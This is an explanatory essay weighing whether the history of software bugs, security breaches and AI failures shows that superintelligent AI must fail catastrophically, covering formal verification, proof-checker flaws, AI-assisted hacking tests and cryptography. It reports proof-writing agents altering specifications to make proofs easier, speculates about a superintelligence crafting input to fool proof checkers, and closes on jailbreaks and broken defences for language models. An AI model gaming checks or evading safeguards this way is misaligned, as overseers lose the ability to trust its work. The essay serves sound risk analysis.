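# Does the record of software bugs, security breaches and AI accidents show that advanced AI must fail catastrophically?

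## What the argument says and who makes it

Some people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to end in catastrophe argue from past failures. Programmers have never learned to write large programs without mistakes. Thieves, spies and hackers keep getting past security measures. AI systems have mislabelled photographs, crashed cars and abused the people they were talking to. Those who make this argument conclude that the protections around a far more capable AI will also fail, and that one failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

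The argument is about superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses humans in practically every cognitive task. Nobody has built one. Its safeguards would be whatever its makers use to keep it harmless, such as training that shapes its aims, a sealed-off computer to run it on, or an off switch. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, so a plane crash or a stolen database does not count.

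Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on both cybersecurity and AI safety, is the argument's best-known advocate. He has made it in papers and interviews since 2016, in wording that shifts from one to the next. Put together, his versions come to six steps:

1. All complex software has faults, that is, defects such as a wrong line of code.
2. Attackers eventually break every security system.
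3. AI systems have always failed at times.
4. So the safeguards on a superintelligence will fail at some time.
5. One such failure may be irrecoverable.
6. So catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone builds such a system.

Steps 1 to 3 describe the past, and step 4 applies them to a system that does not exist yet. Step 6 does not follow from the earlier steps alone. If a failure is certain to happen and may be irrecoverable, then catastrophe is possible. It is nearly certain only if most failures of the safeguards would be fatal, or if failures would keep happening until one was fatal. Yampolskiy relies mostly on the second condition, arguing that the system has to stay safe forever and that nothing stays safe forever.

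### Yampolskiy's statements, 2016 to 2026

The earliest and fullest version of the argument is in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), by Yampolskiy and Spellchecker. (The co-author, listed as M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.) They propose as a "Fundamental Theorem of Security" that every security system will eventually fail, and that anyone whose system has not failed yet should "just wait longer". They give no proof, but offer a long list of forged signatures, picked locks, prison escapes, cracked passwords and hijacked aeroplanes, and assert that every security measure in thousands of years of history eventually failed. A 2019 journal version, which Yampolskiy quotes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), replaces "Theorem" with "Thesis". "Thesis" is the better word, because a theorem would apply to all future systems, while a generalisation from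 locks and passwords applies to a new system only to the extent that it resembles the old ones.

The 2016 paper supports step 3 with a timeline of AI failures, from which Yampolskiy draws the rule that "an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X". He grants that this may seem trivial. Some of the predictions he bases on it are mild, such as that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny and that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not. Few people would dispute these predictions, which describe occasional failures of systems that mostly work.

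To get from there to step 4, he argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to switch between domains as people can, would have the combined abilities of all the narrow systems, and so would also have all their ways of failing, along with new ones that arise from the combination. This does not follow as it stands, because a new program can do everything an older one did without making the same mistakes, and people often write the new one specifically to get rid of them.

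Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, starts from ordinary software instead. He writes that we can infer much about the safety of future intelligent systems from the "abysmal safety and security of modern software". His evidence is that users must accept licence terms in which developers disclaim responsibility for whether the product works, and that internet-connected devices are notoriously insecure. Both observations concern products whose makers had rather little to lose from a defect, so such products may not be the right comparison for a system whose makers have reason to fear it.

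Step 5, the claim that there may be no recovery, rests on a contrast with cybersecurity. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that after an ordinary breach, someone loses money or privacy, or in a bad case a life, and the defenders get another chance. A typical security system also fails only in part, perhaps leaking a little data. They see no second chance with AGI and no partial failure, since people either have a controlled superintelligence or do not. They also do not think testing can help. Software companies normally give an almost finished product to advanced users, who report problems. Nobody would want to find a superintelligence's problems that way, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker think only one test run would ever be possible. Yampolskiy has since added that the more capable a system is, the more damage its failure does.

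In 2024 the interviewer Lex Fridman asked Roman Yampolskiy how likely it was that superintelligent AI would destroy human civilisation within a hundred years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compared controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, an impossible device that would run for ever without a supply of energy. He called the AI equivalent a "perpetual safety machine". He allowed that developers might do a good job with the next few models, but said the systems would keep improving, learning and eventually modifying themselves, and would encounter people who want to misuse them. So the question, he said, is the chance of creating the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs, and then keeping it that way for a hundred years or more.

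The record of failures is too weak to support the analogy with perpetual motion. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy, not because many inventors have failed to achieve it. A history of bugs, however long, does not establish a comparable law.

Yampolskiy used the same image in September 2026, when Nate Hagens interviewed him on the podcast The Great Simplification. He said the machine would have to never make a mistake, however advanced it became and even if hackers got into it, and "I don't think that's a property of complex software systems". He also added people to the record, saying that societies have tried morals, ethics and lie detectors but have never produced a safe human being. He said people have been protected from one another by their roughly equal power, which lets a group restrain an individual. He expects that protection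 to disappear once one party is vastly more intelligent than the rest.

Hagens then asked Yampolskiy whether he had changed his 99 percent odds of human extinction. Yampolskiy said the number just stands for the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence. Anyone asked for the odds of making a perpetual motion machine would say zero without deriving the figure from anything, he said, and his own percentage is likewise "a general statement" whose nines do not correspond to properties of some model. After that, he added, it is only a question of time before the system decides to do something with us.

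Yampolskiy's 99 percent, the near-certainty in step 6, comes from his belief that control is impossible in principle. He did not calculate it from the rate of bugs, breaches and accidents, so a better record would not obviously lower it. The record of failures illustrates his belief and makes it easier to accept.

His practical advice has changed more than his reasoning. In 2016 he saw no conceivable way to enforce a rule against ever building AGI. Ten years later he told Hagens that a pause would not be enough and that general superintelligence has to be banned permanently.

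### What he concedes

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker expect all complicated software to have some bugs, but they also write that software engineers have techniques to find and fix most of the serious ones, and that the resulting product is fit for its purpose. A reader of the interviews could easily miss these concessions about ordinary software. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker doubt that the methods for testing a finished program would carry over to a superintelligence.

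Their conclusions contain the other concession, that people may at best obtain a probabilistic proof that a system respects some fixed set of constraints, and so "at best we will end up with a probabilistically safe system". They mean this as bad news, but the phrase doesn't specify the probability. It covers a system with a one in two chance of disaster as well as one with a one in a billion chance. They also list ways humanity might get lucky, for instance if AGI proves impossible to build or happens to be indifferent to humans.

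Yampolskiy later answered that no such probability is good enough. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), which he wrote with the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt, calls merely probabilistic confidence unacceptable when the stakes are so high. He had already written in 2020 that there is no such thing as partial safety where human existence is at stake. Both statements are judgements about how much risk anyone may take with everybody's life. One can agree with them and still reject step 6, because a risk far below 99 percent can be far too high to accept. The 2020 paper concludes that advanced systems will always carry some risk and that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which is milder than what he says in the interviews.

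### Others who reason this way, and a different argument

Other writers use parts of the same induction but don't conclude that advanced AI must fail catastrophically. Yampolskiy quotes M. Rodd, who wrote in a 1995 engineering article that "anything that can fail, will fail" and that nothing human-made has ever been shown incapable of failing. The passages he quotes from Rodd are about engineered systems in general and how hard it is to measure software reliability. Yampolskiy also quotes a 2012 article on self-improving AI, in which he and J. Fox warned that a single bug "would negate any safety guarantee". A system can lose that guarantee without failing catastrophically.

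A closer parallel is *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*, a blog post by the programmer maraoz, who created OpenZeppelin, a library of tested code for smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Maraoz cites expensive failures in smart contracts, and game-playing AIs that found unintended ways to win, to argue that building software that does what its makers intend is very hard. Maraoz then applies this claim to superintelligence, adding that there may be no time to work out the security problems as people did with cars or spacecraft. The reasoning is nearly the same as Yampolskiy's, but maraoz concludes only that superintelligent AIs "could" kill all humans, and expressly declines to call the problem impossible to solve.

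The argument from experience is also distinct from the mathematical impossibility results that Yampolskiy cites beside it. In the best known of these, *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Such a procedure could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which is known to be impossible. The proof does not depend on the history of bugs. The usual objection, made in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* from CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, is that engineers reason successfully about particular programs every day.

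### Faults, errors and failures

Step 1 is about faults and step 4 is about failures, which engineers have good reason to distinguish. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out definitions for reliability engineers and security specialists to share. It defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. The system may have violated its specification, or the specification may have described the wrong thing. The second kind of failure occurs, for example, when an AI rewarded for possession in football learns to touch the ball again and again, which is what its designers specified but not what they wanted.

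A failure results from an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and the error results from a fault. Programmers call a fault in software a bug. A fault is dormant while it produces no error, and it may stay dormant forever.

One case that maraoz describes shows the whole chain from fault to error to failure. The fault was in Parity, a code library for wallets holding the cryptocurrency Ether. Its developers meant a certain function for internal use only but left it open to the public. This had no effect until 2017, when a user called the function, apparently by accident, and became the library's owner. The error was this change of owner, which put the library in a state its developers had never intended. The failure came when the same user made the library destroy itself, leaving more than $150 million worth of Ether stuck. If the user had stopped one step earlier, or a check had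 blocked the change of owner, the same fault would have cost far less or nothing.

The open function was also a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker could use to make a system do what its owner forbids. A breach is a successful attack on a system's security. It happens only when someone finds and uses a vulnerability and nothing else stops them.

Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never show outside the system and so never cause a failure. So "all complex software has faults" does not by itself imply that all complex software fails, let alone that it fails disastrously. Yampolskiy's demand for zero bugs over a hundred years is a demand for a system without faults. Survival requires only a system without one class of failure, which is a weaker demand, though perhaps still a very hard one to meet. Engineers ordinarily tolerate some failures, and Avižienis and colleagues call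 a system dependable if it can avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. The acceptable number of failures that cause human extinction is zero, and on that point Yampolskiy's standard is right.

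## Is it true that all software has bugs?

Most programmers would accept step 1 without asking for evidence. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021) writes, "All computer software contains defects". He adds that most of them are obscure and inconsequential, which is why the software works most of the time.

"All software has bugs" can mean that every large program has had a fault at some time, that every program has one now, or only that nobody can test a program thoroughly enough to show that it has none. The argument from past failures depends on the claim about the present, because a fault that programmers have already removed cannot cause a failure. Most of the evidence people offer supports only the claim about the past.

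### Counting faults

Engineers usually express the number of faults as a density, the number found per thousand lines of code. A count before release includes everything the programmers and testers caught, most of which they then fix, while a count after release includes only the faults they missed and somebody later noticed. Both counts depend on people finding the faults, so a program nobody has examined closely can seem to have fewer faults than one a team has tested for years.

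Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, gives two second-hand figures for faults per thousand lines of code, "perhaps as many as fifty" and "maybe as few as 2.3". He does not say whether either figure comes from before or after release, which could account for much of the gap. Schneier puts Windows 10 at about 50 million lines, so even the lower figure would mean 115,000 faults, and the higher would mean 2.5 million.

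A better-documented count comes from xv6, a small kernel that MIT uses for teaching. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps running programs apart. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) set out to prove xv6 correct, which forced them to account for every instruction instead of waiting for something to go wrong. They found 10 faults in its 6,657 lines, or 1.5 per thousand. Some could crash the machine, but only in odd circumstances, for example when someone creates so many links to one file that the link counter overflows, and then deletes one.

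Tools that safety-critical products depend on have faults too. A compiler translates code into instructions for the processor, so a faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault.

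In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including several that developers routinely use for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Over the versions they compared, two leading compilers, GCC and LLVM, each became at least a thousand times less likely to crash on a random program, but both still crashed on some.

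The evidence that every large program has had faults is about as strong as evidence for a generalisation from experience can be. It is harder to say whether every program has a fault now, and the place to look for an answer is software that comes with a mathematical proof of correctness.

### What a proof of correctness covers

In formal verification, engineers write a specification, an exact description in logic of what the program should do. They then prove that the code does this for every possible input, and a separate program (a proof checker) checks each step of the proof. Testing, by contrast, tries only a sample of the possible inputs, and a program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion of them.

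The engineers' proof shows that the code meets the specification if certain assumptions hold. It doesn't show that those assumptions are true, or that the specification describes what people want.

The best-known example is seL4, a deliberately small kernel whose developers finished proving its code correct in 2009. The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a case where the verified code, about 10,000 lines, departs from its specification. Code of that length would contain 15 faults at the xv6 rate and 23 at the lower density Yampolskiy gives.

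The programmers' care alone does not seem to explain why no faults have been found in the proved parts of seL4, because the same project produced ordinary faults in code without proofs. People have found faults in versions of the kernel that the proofs do not cover, such as the one for several processor cores. In the verified versions, they have found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out, including the code that starts the machine.

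In *What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 developers list what they take on trust. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. They also assume that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory directly and that the hardware works correctly, so a faulty chip or a cosmic ray could break the system even though the proof is valid. The proof that secrets stay secret does not cover timing channels, in which an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes.

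If a fault means a departure from the specification, seL4's verified code has none, so it is false that every program now has a fault. But a complete computer running seL4 may well have one.

### Where the faults in verified software were

Yang and colleagues also used Csmith to test CompCert, a C compiler whose central stages have a proof of correctness. They found six faults that made it silently produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, which first reads the program, and in code that had no proof at the time. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor also left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so the compiler sometimes produced an instruction that the processor could not execute. A later tool in the chain caught this error.

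The testers found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part of a compiler that rearranges code to make it run faster. At least 124 of the 281 bugs they reported in GCC and LLVM were in that part. After they found faults in CompCert's front end, its developer extended the proofs to some of the code that had failed. Tests using about six years of processor time then found no wrong translations in the version under development.

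CompCert still had milder faults. A comment on *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by the Csmith researcher Regehr, describes tests of later versions in which the compiler reached a case its programmers had forgotten and stopped with an internal error. This is a nuisance for the user, but the compiler stops without producing a wrong program.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or a machine crashes, and such systems are notoriously hard to get right. Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.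 In one typical bug, Verdi's server treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols themselves, the rules that keep the machines consistent, although they spent more than eight months on the search and looked for protocol bugs in particular. Mature distributed systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but CompCert and seL4 show the same pattern.

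A server crash is just as harmful whichever side of the boundary the fault was on. Two of the faults in the verification tools were worse, because they could lead a tool to accept an incorrect program as proved. But the code at the boundary was typically only a few hundred lines, which people can examine far more closely than a whole system. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a test kit for this code that detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

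### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proving most software correct took too much work. seL4's *Fact Sheet* lists 1.3 million lines of proof for the kernel, roughly 130 for each line of verified code. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on AI-written proofs, verified software is used in cryptography, kernels and compilers but remains rare in production systems.

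AI is quickly reducing the work needed to prove software correct. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) had an AI agent prove all 318 theorems in reglang, a library of formal results about regular languages. Earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, proved that one stage of CertiCoq, another verified compiler, is correct. The researchers gave it guidance in English and wrote none of the formal proof.

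The xv6 proof is more ambitious, because it covers a whole kernel that nobody had designed for verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the approach in detail and used Claude Code to help write 1.6 million lines of proof. The project took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. When they could not complete one step of the proof, they discovered a fault in the official model of the RISC-V processor, on which the whole proof rests.

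Their main theorem implies, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a list of errors. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine prints anything, so they ran the system to check that it responds. They also did not prove that information cannot leak from one program to another.

Towards the end of the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned that one of their theorems, meant to show that files survive a power failure, was worthless. It assumed that after every restart the disk held a fresh copy of the original files, instead of whatever was on it when the system crashed. An agent had written this down in a long design document, which they had not read in full. The proof checker could not have caught the problem, because the proof was a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Earlier, agents had also changed specifications to make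 their proofs easier. When agents write the proofs, the main worry is mistakes in the specification, which people still have to find by reading.

In the case of lean-zip, AI agents wrote both the program and the proof. Ten of them built it as a version of zlib, a widely used compression library. They used Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, to prove that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. (Taken alone, that theorem would also hold for a program that "compressed" files by copying them unchanged.)

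*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which a programmer set another AI agent to attack lean-zip. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs as they run. It also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about, with a 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes.

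### Who checks the checker?

Yampolskiy replies that a proof is only as trustworthy as whatever checked it. The checker is itself a program, so it must be verified by another checker, and so on without end. He concludes that verification can never guarantee that a program is correct, though more effort makes it more probable. He also quotes an older warning that a program "proven correct" may still not do what its makers intend.

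Events in 2026 support his point about the checkers. According to the July release notes of Lean (2026), Ramana Kumar found a bug that let a malicious program make Lean accept a proof of any statement, true or false. In September, Lean's developers fixed three more such bugs, which a researcher at OpenAI had found with the company's internal models.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an operation on text for which Lean's logical definition and compiled code gave different results. The company used the mismatch to derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The trick did not exploit a flaw in the checker's core, and anyone who had Lean list the proof's assumptions would have seen an extra one. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within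 five days.

All of these tricks depend on deliberately constructed input. Engineers who make honest mistakes are unlikely to produce it by accident, so the tricks cast little doubt on seL4, whose proofs use a different checker anyway. But a superintelligence that wanted a bad proof accepted might construct such input on purpose. Running a proof through a second, independent checker helps, but one of September's false proofs also got past a checker called nanoda.

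Kumar used the fault to fake a proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, but reviewers could see that it was a cheat. His company uses Candle, a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* nevertheless predicts that within a year some false machine-checked proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

The regress of checkers shows that nobody can be certain a program is free of faults, but not that any particular program has one. Yampolskiy confused these claims on the Lex Fridman Podcast when he said that verification might reach 99.9 percent but never 100, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would still run into a problem. Having 99.9 percent confidence in a proof means there is one chance in a thousand that the proof is flawed. If each decision instead had a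 0.1 percent chance of going wrong, the first failure would come after about a microsecond. When the proof is sound and its assumptions hold, the system can make any number of decisions without violating the specification, so the risk from a flawed proof stays at one in a thousand however long the system runs. The assumptions can still fail over time, as hardware wears out and surroundings change.

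Yampolskiy has a stronger argument about what engineers can specify. He accepts that they can verify small deterministic programs, and wrote in 2020 that a tic-tac-toe program is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". He doubts that they can do the same for software that keeps learning and rewriting its own code, or prove things about the physical world and the people in it. (It is a separate question whether a neural network, which developers train instead of writing line by line, counts as software in this sense.) A kernel's specification can describe what should happen to each byte of memory, but nobody has a comparable description of leaving humanity unharmed, which engineers would need before they could prove that a system meets it.

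### What testing cannot show

The weakest version of the premise, that no amount of testing can show a program to be free of faults, is true. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* recounts how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude Code to find several security holes in the Linux kernel. One had gone unnoticed for 23 years, even though the kernel is one of the most widely used programs in the world. Long use without trouble is therefore poor evidence that a program has no faults, and seL4's clean record would be much weaker evidence without the proof.

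But this version of the claim can't be refuted, because its defender can always say that a clean record just means nobody has found the fault yet. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker tell the owners of unbroken security systems to "just wait longer". If finding bugs in one program after another makes it more likely that the next program has one, then a serious search that finds none has to make it at least a little less likely. Eight months on three distributed systems and six years of processor time on CompCert were serious searches. Anyone who gives them no weight must believe that all software has bugs for some reason other than experience, and the argument from past failures offers no other reason.

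## Is it true that every system gets hacked?

Step 2 of the argument is that attackers eventually break every security system. This could mean that attackers have broken into at least one system of every kind, that anyone willing to pay enough could break into any system, or that attackers will break into every system.

Few people dispute the claim that every kind of system has been hacked. Banks, hospitals, spy agencies and security companies have all suffered breaches, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list of picked locks and forged signatures adds older examples. But a breach of one system doesn't show that every system of the same kind has been hacked. Step 4 is about the safeguards of one particular system, so it needs one of the stronger claims.

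### How many vulnerabilities attackers use

Security researchers publish newly found vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue, the CVE list. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks the list, had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. It also finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of the vulnerabilities, a share that has remained steady. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a similar figure in July for vulnerabilities that AI had found.

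So very few known vulnerabilities lead to a known breach. But the 1.4 percent is a share of vulnerabilities, not a system's chance of being hacked. A system can have many vulnerabilities, and an attacker needs only one. Suppose a company's software contains 100 recorded vulnerabilities, each with an independent 1.4 percent chance of being used by attackers somewhere. The chance that attackers use at least one of them, though not necessarily against this company, is then 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76 percent.

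The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock deliberately does not calculate the percentage of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. For the first eight months of 2026, it separately counts 57,883 published vulnerabilities and 674 that catalogues newly listed as exploited. The number of published records has grown partly because more organisations may now issue them, which doesn't affect what attackers do. The percentage exploited can therefore fall without anyone becoming safer.

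### Breaches nobody sees and systems nobody attacks

News outlets report breaches but not the years without one, so anyone who learns about security from headlines will overestimate how often it fails. Official lists understate it, because they omit attacks that nobody noticed or reported. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck put decoy copies of a medical records program online in seven countries. Over 23 days, attackers made more than 1,000 attacks on the decoys, using eight vulnerabilities, none of which appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. All the attacks came from 12 internet addresses, so there may have been only a few attackers.

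Most systems never face a serious attack. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* notes that close to two billion people were using the internet, many of them neglecting even basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to become victims in any year. It attributes this to the economics of attacks. Some attacks cost about the same however many people they reach, while others take effort for each victim. An attacker who has to work on victims one at a time needs rich ones and a way to identify them.

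*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) argues that an attack on a whole population has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of somebody's dog might occasionally get a thief into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost more than the accounts it opened were worth. Many people with weak passwords are safe for this reason, although a thief who targeted one of them in particular would get in.

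These unharmed users are evidence against the claim that attackers will break into every system. But they are little comfort to the owner of a system that somebody badly wants to break into, and the safeguards on a superintelligence would surely be such a target. The economic protection may also be getting weaker for everyone else. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, and that AI is making attacks faster and cheaper. The weaknesses involved were all old ones that organisations had left open and attackers were now getting round to exploiting.

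### What a break-in costs

The claim that anyone willing to pay enough could break into any system is more plausible, and there is now some evidence about the price. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the institute's hardest test so far, on a simulated company network. Unlike in its earlier simulations, the institute had deliberately left no way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from a security firm.

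OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. A typical (median) run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and the quickest cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", the institute's chief executive wrote. As recently as April, the AI Security Institute had reported the first model to complete a much easier simulation, of a small and weakly defended network, which it did in only 3 of 10 attempts.

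The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that stop the models from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff would be harder to break into, but the test did not measure how much harder. Some targets also withstood attack. In the tests on real software and hardware described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite".

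The claim about price is well supported for ordinary company networks, and AI is quickly bringing the price down. It's harder to say whether the claim holds for every system, since a proof like seL4's may leave an attacker no way through the verified code at any price. The attacker could still bribe an administrator. If bribery counts, nearly every system has a price, and better software will not change that because the weakness is in the people around the system.

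### "Just wait longer"

As with bugs, a system going without a breach, for however long, can't disprove the claim that attackers will break into every system, because Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's advice is to "just wait longer."

The Microsoft researcher Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that if someone predicts an event without giving a time limit, the prediction can be confirmed but never refuted. His example is the claim that a thief will guess a six-character bank password. However many years pass without a theft, one could still happen later. Herley says he has used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

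Herley argues that weakening the prediction to say only that a breach *can* happen turns it into a definition of "insecure", which implies nothing about what attackers will do. Adding "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" makes the prediction impossible to refute, because if nobody gets in, one can always say that the attackers were not motivated enough. The claim about price is also impossible to refute until somebody names a price, as in "An AI model can break into this network for $168", which a test could have refuted.

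Herley was writing about security advice, such as rules for choosing passwords, and his argument does not show that predictions of failure are false. It is equally a problem for optimists, because no observation can show that a system is secure. A prediction without a deadline may be certain to come true. If the chance of a breach in any year never fell below one percent, a breach would become more likely than not after 69 years, and practically certain in the long run. If the chance were one in a million per year, a breach would become more likely than not after about 693,000 years. "Eventually" covers both cases, and a list of past breaches does not show which of them a new system resembles, or whether its yearly chance of a breach has any lower limit.

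Owners also retire their systems eventually, and nobody can break into a computer that was scrapped ten years ago. If it was never breached while in use, it is a permanent counterexample to the claim that attackers break into every system. Some of the computers with no known breach will have had one that nobody noticed, but it is hard to believe that all of them did. Taken literally, then, step 2 is almost certainly false.

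Yampolskiy could answer that nobody will be able to retire a superintelligence, so its safeguards would have to last forever. That may be true of superintelligence, but the history of locks and passwords is not evidence for it.

### The mixed record of cryptography

Even if no observation can show that a system is secure, people can learn from failed attempts to break it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security claims to scientific theories, which researchers improve by looking for counterexamples. Cryptographers have worked this way for decades, publishing their algorithms and inviting anyone to attack them. This makes their record more informative than a list of successful breaches.

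Several cryptographic standards have been broken. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that could find a key for DES, the US encryption standard of 1977, in less than three days. Researchers later broke MD5 and SHA-1, two widely used methods of computing a digital fingerprint for a file. AES, the successor to DES, has resisted attack much better. The US government adopted it in 2001, and ten years later cryptographers published an attack on the full algorithm that was only about four times faster than trying every key, which is still far too slow to be practical.

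One cipher, the one-time pad, is provably unbreakable when used correctly. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that the encrypted message then reveals nothing about the original except its length, however powerful the attacker's computer. Soviet spies used one-time pads, but the people who printed them duplicated some of the keys, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic. This did not contradict Shannon's proof, which assumes that each key is used only once. In the cases of verified software, the faults were similarly in parts that had not been verified.

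RSA, which dates from 1977, shows how defenders can respond when attacks get easier. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the public record for factoring one of RSA's challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026 it rose to 862 bits and then to 896, both times with the help of AI agents that adapted existing software. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, warned that many organisations with large stocks of processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. Cryptographers had advised against keys of that length for over a decade, and the usual minimum is now 2,048 bits. Breaking a longer key by the same method takes far more computation.

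A longer key may not protect against the weaknesses found more recently. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies did not name any algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

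According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint notice the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

This is better evidence for Yampolskiy than the factoring record is. It suggests that mathematicians can overlook a weakness in cryptography on which much of the world relies, and that surviving human attacks is weaker evidence of security once AI is attacking too. But a weakness can be found before it leads to a breach. Here, the researchers who found it warned the government, and a replacement was ready. Users of the weak cryptography have time to switch, which is the second chance that Yampolskiy thinks nobody would get with a superintelligence.

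### The safeguards on AI models

The safeguards on today's AI models are the closest existing analogue to a superintelligence's safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that check its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these protections.

Nicholas Carlini, who found the old Linux vulnerability with Claude Code, has spent much of his career breaking such defences. His early work was on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misreads them. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and one in part. One of the remaining two was never claimed to give full protection, and the model it defended still misread about half of the altered pictures. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini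 and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they tried. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past twelve defences for language models, and against most of them more than 90 percent of attempts succeeded. Most of the twelve had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero.

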